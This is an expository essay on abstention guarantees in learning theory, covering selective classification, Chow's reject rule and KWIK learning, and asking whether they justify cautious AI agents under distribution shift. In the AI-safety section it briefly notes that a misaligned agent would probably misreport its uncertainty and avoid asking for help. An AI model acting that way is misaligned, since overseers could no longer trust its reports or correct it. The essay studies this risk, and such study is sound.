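# Abstention guarantees for agents acting outside their training data

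## What abstention guarantees promise and what an agent needs from them

In machine learning, a predictor that can abstain may answer "I don't know" instead of making a prediction. A diagnostic program could refer an unusual scan to a radiologist, and a self-driving car could return control to its driver in unfamiliar weather. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) count Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies of abstention. Several branches of learning theory have since taken up the idea, describing abstention as rejecting, refusing, stopping or outputting the symbol ⊥.

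Ordinary learning theory doesn't need abstention, because it assumes that the inputs a learner meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Without that assumption, no one can guarantee accuracy. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) treats this impossibility as well known, except when every input is at most a fixed number of times more likely in use than in training, in which case a learner can do without abstaining. When inputs may be entirely new, the remaining theorems bound how often a learner errs when it answers and how often it abstains.

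Such theorems suggest that agents, which act in the world as well as label inputs, should act where their model is good and abstain elsewhere. It is harder to say whether the theorems justify this design, because most of them concern a predictor that handles one input after another and has no influence on what arrives next. An agent does influence what arrives next, and the world keeps changing while it abstains.

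### Why one number is not enough

A bound on errors is worthless by itself, since a learner can meet it by never answering. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) call a learner reliable if the program it produces answers "Yes" only on positive cases and "No" only on negative ones. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also require the learner to be useful, which means that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random training examples, the program abstains on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases drawn from the same distribution. In their example, which uses the tax-law concept of a dependent, a program may fail to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives are all dead, provided that it answers "I don't know" and that such cases are rare.

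El-Yaniv and Wiener put the two numbers in the form that most later work uses. A selective classifier is a pair $(f,g)$, where $f$ makes predictions and $g(x)$ is the probability of predicting at all on input $x$. For inputs $X$ with true labels $Y$,

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the learner predicts, and selective error is the error rate among those cases only. The division matters. A classifier that answers one case in ten, and gets one in a hundred of those answers wrong, has a selective error of 1 percent, although it errs on only one case in a thousand overall.

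Research on agents uses other names for the same pair of demands. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that imitates an expert and may abstain partway through a task. They call it complete if it rarely abstains in the environment where it trained, and sound if, in a changed environment, its cost before abstaining is at most slightly higher than the expert's. An agent needs both properties, since it could be sound but useless by always abstaining, or complete but unsafe by never abstaining. Completeness is required only in the training environment because a new environment may consist entirely of states the training data don't cover, where abstaining is the right response. The requirement therefore limits only false abstentions, meaning abstentions on cases that come from the training distribution.

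Lowering one of the two numbers tends to raise the other. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) explains that a learner abstains where it is unsure, which is also where it would err relatively often if it had to answer. In some settings this tradeoff is provably unavoidable. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers a stream of $T$ random inputs into which an adversary inserts its own, with a learner that does not know the underlying distribution. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and any learning algorithm, some adversary that fixes its choices in advance forces either on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes or on the order of $T^{1-\alpha}$ false abstentions. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and 10,000 rounds, that means roughly a hundred mistakes or a hundred false abstentions, up to constant factors.

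### A robot that learns what it can lift

A small example defines the terms that all of these results use. The builders of a warehouse robot want it to learn the heaviest load it can lift safely. In each trial, the robot lifts a load of known weight and an engineer records whether the lift was safe. Suppose the lifts at 12, 25 and 40 kilograms were safe and those at 60 and 75 were not. The unknown rule is a threshold: every load up to some weight $\theta$ is safe, and every heavier load is unsafe.

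The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner searches, here all thresholds, one for each value of $\theta$. The problem is realizable if the true rule belongs to that class. The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit all the labeled data so far, here every threshold from 40 kilograms up to, but not including, 60. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which two hypotheses in the version space disagree, here the weights strictly between 40 and 60 kilograms.

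If the robot answers outside the disagreement region and abstains inside it, it never gives a wrong answer, provided the problem is realizable and the engineer's records are correct. Under those conditions, the true threshold is in the version space, so any answer that all the surviving thresholds agree on is correct.

If the $m$ trial loads and the next load are independent draws from one distribution $P$, and no two weigh the same, the robot abstains on the next load with probability at most $2/(m+1)$. The next load can fall in the gap only if it is the heaviest safe load or the lightest unsafe one among all $m+1$. Because the draws are equally likely to arrive in any order, each of those two loads has a $1/(m+1)$ chance of being the next one. After 199 trials, the robot abstains on at most one load in a hundred on average, and its selective error is zero.

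The guarantee of no errors holds for any loads, but the one-in-a-hundred figure holds only for loads drawn from $P$. If the warehouse takes on a customer whose crates all weigh between 45 and 55 kilograms, the robot from the five trials still makes no mistakes, but it lifts none of them.

Abstaining on ambiguous inputs is different from abstaining on unfamiliar ones. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Suppose the support of $P$ runs from 10 to 80 kilograms. A 50-kilogram crate is inside the support but still ambiguous. A 200-kilogram engine block is far outside it, but the robot classifies it without abstaining because every surviving threshold marks it unsafe. That extrapolation depends entirely on realizability. If the gripper crushes very light boxes, the true rule is an interval and no threshold is correct. Every surviving threshold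 still marks a 2-kilogram box safe, so the robot doesn't abstain and crushes the box.

A hypothesis class that includes every possible way of marking weights safe or unsafe must contain the true rule, but it would make the robot abstain on every new weight forever. For any untried weight, some of the rules that fit the past trials mark it safe and others mark it unsafe. Much of the difficulty with abstention guarantees is finding a class large enough to contain the true rule and small enough for old cases to determine the answer in new ones.

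Theorists measure the size of a class in two ways that matter here. The VC dimension, written $d$, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can label any single weight safe or unsafe, but no threshold can label 30 kilograms unsafe and 50 kilograms safe. The same problem arises for any two weights, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. When a learner trains on random samples, the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

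The Littlestone dimension is the counterpart for inputs that an adversary chooses one at a time. It is the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee in the realizable case, and it equals the depth of the deepest full binary tree of inputs in which every path of yes-or-no labels, from root to leaf, fits some hypothesis in the class. For thresholds on a line it is infinite. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses thresholds to illustrate this gap between the random and the adversarial case. Abstaining does not close the gap, because someone who picks each load after seeing the last result can offer 50 kilograms, then 55, then 52.5, always within the range that earlier results leave undecided. That range shrinks but never vanishes, so a robot that must not err has to abstain every time.

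### How the idea entered AI safety

In a 2014 research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein described the problem of recognizing cases that a system's training data leave undecided, which they called inductive ambiguity identification. Two texts from 2016 considered learners that abstain as a possible solution. In *Reliable prediction*, a short entry on the wiki Arbital, jessicat (2016) argued that most of statistical learning theory gives bounds too weak for settings where a single mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe, and called for predictors that are either reliable or able to indicate when they might not be. In the entry's example, a learner consults a hundred experts, one of whom is good, and answers only if those with a good record agree to within a small margin. Otherwise it abstains, sees a human's answer and adjusts its ratings of the experts.

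In the same year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed the problem first among eight and kept its 2014 name. It explains the problem with an often-told parable in which an army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but it has only learned to detect brightness, because every Soviet tank in the photographs stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. The army needed a classifier that could detect that its training data contained no Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask for guidance.

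They wanted guarantees that after some period a system makes no significant mistakes at all, so they set aside methods whose answers are right about 95 percent of the time. They considered KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning the closest candidate, because it requires every answer to be accurate and bounds the number of abstentions. If a KWIK learner has one hypothesis based on tank type and another based on brightness, it abstains on an American tank in sunshine because the two hypotheses conflict.

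Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear rules, and that the guarantees required realizability. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a MIRI talk on the agenda, says of the second obstacle that the actual universe will not be in the hypothesis class, "since your hypotheses need to fit in your head."

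A decade later, Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a 2026 agenda from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the principle its fullest statement. Plaut argues that many safety failures happen under distribution shift, when the situations in use differ from those in training. One of his examples is a fatal collision that US accident investigators attributed partly to a self-driving car's inability to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Since training can never cover every situation, he proposes that agents detect when a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain and then act cautiously, by asking for help or doing something safe.

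Plaut argues that training alone can't ensure that an agent generalizes correctly, because the training data may not determine which generalization is correct. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients, and is then used on a counter with a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three possibilities fit the training data equally well. In the terms of the lifting example, three rules remain in the version space, and they disagree on every state in which the robot might break a vase. More trials without vases would eliminate none of these rules. Trials with vases would show the robot how to treat vases, but not the next unforeseen object.

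The vase is a harder case than the 50-kilogram crate. The crate's weight falls between loads the robot has tried, on a scale its hypotheses already use. If a coffee robot's hypotheses don't include vases, its surviving rules can't disagree about them, so a test for disagreement finds nothing and the robot carries on. Taylor and colleagues had seen the same difficulty in Bayesian classifiers, which detect the ambiguity about brightness only if they contain a variable for it.

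The agenda draws together projects that Plaut and his collaborators had already carried out: theorems about asking a mentor (a person or policy that can supply the right action), experiments on agents that pursue the wrong goal in video games, and tests of language-model agents that are allowed to quit. Plaut grants that the principle leaves out failures already present in training and harms that arise when several agents, each safe alone, interact. He also grants that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He replies that caution belongs in the training process, where designers can give an agent a reason to ask by making it uncertain about its own objective. This division of labor is reasonable, but it means that a guarantee about a learner that abstains honestly presupposes that training has produced one.

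### From theorem to agent

The argument for an abstaining agent is that it does useful work and little harm because a theorem bounds its errors in the states where it acts and its abstentions in the states it trained on. This conclusion follows only under four conditions. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, so each kind of guarantee has to be checked against each condition separately.

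1. The agent can tell which states it models well. For the lifting robot, disagreement among thresholds does this exactly, on the assumption that some threshold is true. For a neural network nobody can list the version space, and engineers usually substitute some score of the network's confidence. Taylor and colleagues already described neural networks as notoriously overconfident. A score of this kind may work well in practice, but it does not inherit the proof.

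2. The agent abstains rarely enough to be useful. A bound on false abstentions is silent about coverage in a new environment, which can fall to zero without violating any theorem, as it did with the 45-to-55-kilogram crates. Long tasks make even a small rate expensive. An agent that abstains in 1 percent of states, independently at each step, gets through a task of 100 steps without abstaining only about 37 percent of the time. Goel, Pei and Wang therefore count abstentions per task and not per step.

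3. The guarantee covers the states that the agent's own actions lead to. In the trials, loads arrived at random. A robot that stacks boxes before lifting them chooses its own loads, and if its builders reward heavy stacks, it will work at the edge of the gap, where its data are thinnest. Other people react too: in the tank parable, as Taylor and colleagues extend it, the Soviets learn of the classifier and begin to disguise their tanks. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, designed their framework for inputs that depend on the learner's behavior, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs. The price is that many classes which are easy to learn from random samples, thresholds on a line among them, admit no finite bound on abstentions.

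4. Abstaining is harmless, or someone answers. For a classifier an abstention has a fixed price, and the option pays when that price is well below the cost of an error. An agent that abstains still needs a fallback action, something to do when nobody replies, such as braking or doing nothing. A robot that abstains before it grips a crate loses a minute. With the crate already over an aisle, it must hold, lower or release the load, and each of these can go wrong. Goel, Pei and Wang count costs only up to the moment of abstention, so their bound does not register a crash that comes after it. Their own illustration is a car from sunny roads that pulls over in a blizzard, which supposes a place to pull over and enough grip to reach it. Help from a person removes the difficulty only if it comes in time. Plaut concedes that people may respond too slowly, and that beyond some ratio of agents to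 supervisors asking becomes impractical. He would not deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to put them there anyway, and for that reason he also studies agents that have nobody to ask.

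## The reject option when deployment resembles training

Abstention is easiest to analyze when deployment cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers in pattern recognition call abstention in this setting the reject option. Their oldest rule compares the loss from an error with the loss from abstaining, and a later rule allows no errors.

### Weighing an error against a call for help

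Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 concern a learner that already knows, for each input, how probable each answer is. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost $c$, and let $p$ be the probability that the likeliest answer is right. Answering then costs $1-p$ on average, so the learner should answer exactly when

$$1-p \le c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge 1-c.$$

Making this comparison separately for each input also minimizes the total loss, because in Chow's setting no answer affects which input comes next. With only two possible answers, $p$ is never below $1/2$, so a learner whose loss for abstaining is more than $1/2$ never abstains.

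Suppose the warehouse robot must either lift each crate or call a person to do it. A failed lift has a loss of 100 and a call has a loss of 2. Dividing both by 100 gives $c = 0.02$, so the robot should lift only crates that it has at least a 98 percent chance of lifting safely. The expected loss from lifting is 3 at 97 percent, which is more than the loss from a call, and 1 at 99 percent, which is less.

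Now suppose that 1,000 crates arrive. The risk of failure is 0.1 percent for 700 of them, 1 percent for 200, 5 percent for 80 and 30 percent for the last 20. The robot can set its limit after any of these groups:

| Highest risk the robot accepts | Coverage | Expected failures | Selective error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.10% | 670 |
| 1% | 90% | 2.7 | 0.30% | 470 |
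| 5% | 98% | 6.7 | 0.68% | 710 |
| 30% | 100% | 12.7 | 1.27% | 1,270 |

Chow's rule picks the second row, which has the lowest cost. The rows trace a curve of selective error against coverage, which rises because extending coverage adds riskier crates. A builder who can't assign a cost to failure can still use the curve by fixing one quantity and optimizing the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that fixing coverage suits cases where a human expert can handle only a limited number of referrals. Fixing the selective error is harder in theory. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), no one had formally shown which strategy then gives the most coverage, even for a learner that knows all the probabilities. In the example, a selective error limit of 0.5 percent allows the robot to lift 40 of the 80 crates in the third group, for 94 percent coverage.

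The cost of abstaining may also depend on the state. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) mostly treats $c$ as a constant but notes that its results extend to a cost that varies with the input. This matters for an agent in the middle of a task. If a call costs 2 while the crate is on the floor but 60 once it hangs over an aisle, the chance of success required to act falls from 98 percent to 40 percent.

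### Why the rule needs true probabilities

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that the error rate can be computed from the abstention rates. In the table, lowering the limit from 5 percent to 1 percent makes the robot abstain on 80 more crates and prevents four failures, which is 5 percent of 80. Someone who knew only how many crates the robot declined at each limit could therefore work out how many lifts would fail.

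The calculation is correct only if the stated risks are accurate. If the robot estimates a 1 percent risk for the crates in the third group, it lifts them and incurs a loss of 710 instead of 470. A robot that halves every risk still ranks the crates correctly, so its builders can restore the right behavior by moving the limit. If it ranks risky crates ahead of safe ones, no single limit recovers the best curve. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help when a classifier is overconfident about one answer and accurate about another.

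Builders can test whether lifts rated 98 percent safe succeed 98 percent of the time, but the test only establishes an average over the sampled cases. A neural network's confidence score has the same limitation, however carefully engineers fit the threshold.

### Acting only where every surviving hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 rule does not require probabilities. The learner answers only where all hypotheses in the version space agree, as the lifting robot did, so its selective error is exactly zero in the realizable case.

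No other rule that is certain to make no errors has higher coverage. Suppose another rule answers "safe" on a load that one surviving hypothesis marks unsafe. That hypothesis could be the true one, since it could have produced the same training data, and the rule would then be wrong. Balsubramani points out that this argument does not rule out a rule that abstains less but is error-free only with high probability.

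After 999 trials, the bound of $2/(m+1)$ means that the lifting robot abstains on at most 0.2 percent of loads on average. If loads are spread uniformly from 10 to 80 kilograms, the gap in which it abstains averages at most 140 grams.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a bound that holds for any finite class. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data,

$$\text{coverage} \ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\,\min\{|F|,|X|\}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

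where $|F|$ is the number of hypotheses and $|X|$ the number of possible inputs. The size of the class is expensive here. With 1,000 hypotheses and at least as many inputs, the bound requires about 69,600 examples to guarantee 99 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence. An ordinary learner, which always answers and may err on 1 percent of cases, needs about 990, because its bound contains only the logarithm of $|F|$.

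A different warehouse problem shows why the robot may have to abstain much more often than an ordinary learner errs. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 suppliers ships crates with weak handles. Each sound crate rules out only one supplier, so until the robot finds the weak handles, it must abstain on every supplier it has not tried. An ordinary learner can assume that all the handles are sound and be wrong about only one supplier. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class of this form to show that their bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

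For other classes the bound is far too pessimistic. If the robot's scale reads in steps of 100 grams, there are about 700 possible thresholds between 10 and 80 kilograms. After 999 trials the bound guarantees only 51 percent coverage, although the robot will cover at least 99.8 percent on average.

Tolerating a few errors can avoid many abstentions. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the strict rule may abstain on up to 7 percent of cases under the bounds, while a learner that guesses throughout the disagreement region errs on at most about 0.1 percent. Whether to use the strict rule depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention, the same question Chow considered.

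A learner can apply the rule without listing the version space. It adds the new input to the training data, once with each label, and looks each time for a hypothesis that fits. If it finds one both times, it abstains. For linear separators, which classify inputs by which side of a line or hyperplane they fall on, this takes two standard computations per input. The same test can improve any other method of abstaining, since a learner in the realizable case never needs to abstain where all hypotheses that fit the training data agree.

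### Early warnings about the price of reliability

The idea of answering only on agreement is older than this theory. Rivest and Sloan used it in 1988 to teach a program complicated concepts one subconcept at a time. In each lesson the program keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples, and in later lessons it uses only examples on which all the formulas kept for each earlier subconcept agree. A helpful teacher has to break the concept into steps simple enough that each has only a modest number of candidates. The surviving formulas can each be wrong in a different place, so the region where they disagree can grow linearly with their number, as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound, even if each formula's error is small.

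Without such a teacher, the prospects looked poor. According to Hopkins, Kane and Lovett's *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019), theorists had mostly abandoned Rivest and Sloan's model by the early 1990s, after a series of negative results. Kivinen's *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions* (1990) had shown that even learning rectangles, where the positive cases fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, takes exponentially many examples when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

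Suppose a robot has 20 sensors with independent, uniformly distributed readings, and a state is safe when every reading lies in the middle half of its range. About one random state in a million is safe. Until the robot has seen a safe state, its data fit both a tiny safe box around any untried state and a safe box that excludes that state. It must therefore abstain on every untried state until it sees a safe one, which takes roughly a million examples. A learner that always answers "unsafe" would be wrong about once in a million cases. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, adds that if the distribution can be anything, no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles reliably and usefully.

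Linear separators can fail just as badly. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with positive cases on one and negative cases on the other. Any line that passes between the arcs classifies everything correctly. But each new point on an arc lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier points, so some lines that fit the earlier examples group it with its neighbors and others separate it from them. Coverage is therefore zero after any finite number of examples. Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of only 3, so a low VC dimension, though enough for ordinary learning, does not guarantee any coverage.

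The result is better when few training points lie on the outer boundary of the data. For inputs in $k$ dimensions drawn from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{coverage} \ \ge\ 1-O\!\left(\frac{(\log m)^{k^2}}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\delta^{(k+3)/2}}\right).$$

Most points in a Gaussian cloud are interior, so a small subset of the data determines the version space. They describe this as a powerful result, but the exponent $k^2$ limits its use. Leaving out the constant and the factor in $\delta$, the subtracted term falls below 1 after about 5,500 examples in two dimensions, and in three only after about 25 trillion. The bound may well overstate how often the rule abstains. For inputs spread uniformly over a ball, however, Hopkins and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds for any reliable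 learner. Up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend only on $k$, abstaining on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases takes

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(k+1)/2}$$

examples. In nine dimensions, with $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, that is on the order of ten billion, compared with about a thousand for ordinary learning.

Hopkins and colleagues also found a way around this obstacle by letting the learner ask for more than labels. It can ask which of two inputs lies further toward the positive side, much as one might ask an engineer which of two lifts came closer to failing. For a broad family of distributions, such comparisons reduce the number of examples needed to roughly $k/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) extends the approach to more classes and kinds of question, and to learners with very little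 memory. For an agent, the kind of feedback its supervisors give can therefore matter more than the amount.

### Noisy labels and the link to active learning

If an engineer records one lift wrongly, the version space may no longer contain the true threshold, and zero error is then no longer guaranteed. In their 2011 sequel, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore keep every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest in the class. The learner answers only where all of these hypotheses agree. With high probability, its answers match those of the best hypothesis in the class, including that hypothesis's mistakes.

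As Balsubramani presents the algorithm, a hypothesis stays in if its training error exceeds the lowest by no more than

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\left(d\ln(2em/d)+\ln(8/\delta)\right)}{m}}.$$

This margin shrinks slowly. For the lifting robot, with $d = 1$ and 95 percent confidence, it is 66 percentage points after 999 trials. If the true threshold is in the middle of the range, those trials rule out no thresholds, so the robot abstains on every load. After 100,000 trials the margin is still 7.6 points, and the robot abstains on about 15 percent of loads even if all the records happen to be correct. The strict rule abstained on 0.2 percent of loads after 999 trials.

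How quickly abstention declines depends on the disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced. For each $r$, the definition considers all hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a fraction $r$ of cases. It divides the fraction of cases on which at least one of them differs from the best one by $r$, and the coefficient is the largest such ratio over all $r$. For thresholds it is 2, because the hypotheses close to the best one differ from it only just above and just below the true threshold. In the supplier problem, with all 1,000 suppliers equally common, each of the other hypotheses differs from the best one on just two suppliers, but together these differences cover all 1,000, so the coefficient is 500.

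El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the abstention rate falls in proportion to $B D\, m^{-\beta/2}$, where $D$ is the disagreement coefficient. The constants $B$ and $\beta$ describe how closely a hypothesis must resemble the best one when its error is nearly as low. The guarantee therefore requires that hypotheses of similar accuracy mostly agree and that they disagree on the same inputs, in addition to a tolerance for noise.

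The coefficient also appears in the theory of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labeled. A standard method requests a label only when hypotheses in the version space disagree, which is when the strict rule abstains, so fewer abstentions mean fewer labels. If the 999 trial loads arrived one at a time and the robot asked for outcomes only for loads inside its current gap, it would need about 14 outcomes on average. Balsubramani describes a general version of this link, in which the number of labels needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if the abstention rate falls nearly as fast as $1/m$.

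### Where the proofs need matching distributions

The coverage bound for finite classes uses the assumption of matching distributions in a single step. Consider a set of hypotheses that disagree with one another on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases. They can all survive training only if every training example lands where they agree, and

$$\Pr[\text{all } m \text{ examples land where they agree}] \ \le\ (1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

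There are at most $2^{\min\{|F|,|X|\}}$ sets to consider, and adding up their probabilities gives the bound. The step works because $\varepsilon$ is both the share of new cases on which the hypotheses disagree and the chance that a single training example exposes their disagreement. These two quantities are equal only if training examples and new cases come from the same distribution.

If training and deployment cases come from different distributions, every new case can fall in the disagreement region, as the 45-to-55-kilogram crates did. If no input is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in training, the abstention rate grows at most tenfold, so the lifting robot's rate would rise from 0.2 percent to no more than 2 percent. Without such a limit, the theorem still guarantees zero error but does not guarantee any coverage.

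The other rules lose more of their guarantees when the inputs change. With noisy labels, the best hypothesis for the training distribution may be a poor one for later cases, so matching its answers does not protect the learner. Chow's rule would still be safe if the learner knew the true probability for every input and those probabilities stayed the same. But an estimate that is accurate on average over the training distribution may be badly wrong on the inputs that become common in use.

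An adversary can easily exploit this. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) observe in *Beyond Perturbations* that anyone who finds a single misclassified input can repeat it. Suppose that a filter for explicit images answers on 90 percent of images and is wrong on 0.3 percent of those. A spammer who tries random images will get a wrong answer about once in 370 attempts. If the spammer then sends only that image, the filter's coverage and selective error are both 100 percent.

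The attack works on any confidence score and any threshold that the designers fix in advance, as long as the classifier gets one image wrong with a score above the threshold. If the designers raise the threshold past that image's score, the spammer can look for another. The only safe threshold is one above which the classifier makes no mistakes, and the designers would have to know every mistake to find it. In an experiment on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues built a test set for this attack by repeating letters that a trained classifier had misread. Only the number of copies is suspicious, so the algorithms that resist the attack examine a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding where to abstain.

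A robot can repeat an error without any adversary. Suppose it wrongly rates a crate 99 percent safe, then its grip slips and leaves the crate where it was. The next camera image is almost identical and gets the same score, so a fixed threshold lets the robot try again.

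## Knows-what-it-knows learning for arbitrary sequences of states

An agent's actions change the inputs it receives. A warehouse robot that finds a faster route through the loading dock starts to meet wet floors and ramps that its old route never crossed, and a coverage bound for random states from the old route no longer applies. Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning avoids this problem because its guarantees hold for any sequence of inputs, including one that the learner's own behavior produces. Li and colleagues defined the framework in 2008, after observing that the exploration algorithms with the best guarantees all distinguished what they had learned accurately from what they had not.

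### The protocol

Before learning starts, the learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class $H$, an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. An adversary picks the true rule $h^*$ from $H$ and keeps it secret. Each round then has the same steps:

1. The adversary picks an input $x$, possibly in light of everything the learner has done so far.
2. The learner either predicts a value or abstains.
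3. If it predicts, the value must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $h^*(x)$. One prediction outside this margin makes the whole run a failure.
4. If it abstains, it observes the true value, or a noisy version of it. After a prediction it observes nothing.

A run may fail with probability at most $\delta$. The total number of abstentions must stay below a bound $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$, which ideally grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem. Neither requirement depends on the length of the run, so with $\delta = 0.05$, a robot has at least a 95 percent chance of never giving an inaccurate answer, whether it works for a week or for ten years.

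The adversary comes from the older mistake-bound model, in which the learner must answer every time and theorists bound the number of mistakes it makes. KWIK learning bounds the number of abstentions instead. A KWIK learner that guesses wherever it would have abstained makes at most $B$ mistakes, so any class that is easy to learn in KWIK is also easy to learn in the mistake-bound model. The converse is false, as several examples below show.

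The proofs don't depend on where $x$ comes from, so they still hold when the robot's choice of route determines the sequence. The bound limits the total number of abstentions but not their timing, so the robot may work for years without abstaining and then abstain hundreds of times in a row on its first day in the loading dock.

### Ruling out hypotheses and solving for costs

The simplest KWIK algorithm, enumeration, is the agreement rule from the previous section with inputs arriving one at a time. Whenever the learner abstains, the label it then receives rules out at least one remaining hypothesis. Since the true hypothesis is never ruled out, the learner abstains at most $|H|-1$ times.

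In an example by Li and colleagues, a bar's regulars include an instigator and a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorizes outcomes may abstain once on each. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration abstains at most 89 times. Suppose a fight breaks out when only Ann, Bob and Carl are in. The instigator must be one of these three and the peacemaker one of the other seven, which leaves 21 possible assignments. If Ann comes the next night with all seven of the others, the owner can confidently predict peace under any of the 21 assignments, because the peacemaker must be there.

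The framework also covers numerical predictions. In Li and colleagues' main example, an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each edge has a known vector $x$ of three numbers, and crossing it costs $w\cdot x$, where the weights $w = [1,2,0]$ are the same for every edge and unknown to the agent. All three paths share four edges with the vector $[1,1,1]$ and differ in the rest.

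| Path | Other edges | True cost | Cost if $w$ were $[1,1,1]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | $[0,0,1]$, $[0,0,1]$ | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | $[1,0,0]$ | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | $[0,1,1]$, $[0,0,0]$ | 14 | 14 |

An agent that guesses might start with the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It observes that $[1,1,1]$ costs 3 and $[1,0,0]$ costs 1. The weights $[1,1,1]$ fit both observations and give the middle path the lowest predicted cost, so the agent always takes it and never learns that the top path costs less.

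A KWIK learner works out which costs its observations determine. Since $[0,1,1] = [1,1,1]-[1,0,0]$, that edge must cost $3-1=2$ whatever the weights are, and the bottom path must cost 14. No combination of the observed vectors gives $[0,0,1]$, so the learner abstains on it. Li and colleagues have the agent temporarily assume that the unknown edge is free, which makes the top path worth trying. The agent then observes a cost of 0, and its data determine all three weights. With $d$ weights, such an agent takes a suboptimal path at most $d$ times, because each one reveals the cost of a vector that is linearly independent of the earlier ones.

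### Learning from noisy observations

Noise makes knowledge more expensive. To predict the probability that a biased coin lands heads, a learner that could observe this probability directly would abstain once. If it sees only individual flips, it abstains for the first

$$B(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

flips and afterwards predicts the share of heads it has seen. An accuracy of 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes 738 flips. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

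For linear functions of $d$ variables, such as the path costs, noise raises the bound on abstentions from $d$ to $\tilde O(d^3/\varepsilon^4)$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues took this result from an algorithm by Strehl and Littman. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2009) reduced the bound to about $\tilde O(d/\varepsilon^4)$. With ten variables and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound from ten million abstentions to 100,000.

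Their algorithm shows how a learner can measure its own ignorance without listing any hypotheses. It maintains the matrix

$$Q=\Big(I+\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1},$$

where the sum runs over the inputs on which it has abstained. The vector $Qx$ is short if the learner has often observed inputs in the direction of $x$, and long if that direction is new. The learner abstains when the length of $Qx$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. For inputs of length at most 1, the sum of the diagonal entries of $Q$ starts at $d$, always stays positive and falls by at least $\alpha^2/2$ with each abstention, so the learner abstains fewer than $2d/\alpha^2$ times. Accurate predictions require a threshold of roughly $\varepsilon^2$, which gives the factor of $1/\varepsilon^4$.

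Balsubramani mentions a bound of only $\tilde O(d/\varepsilon^2)$ for adversaries that fix the whole sequence of inputs in advance. In the same example, that would be about 1,000 abstentions. An agent that chooses its route based on what it has learned can't rely on this bound, because its later inputs depend on its earlier observations.

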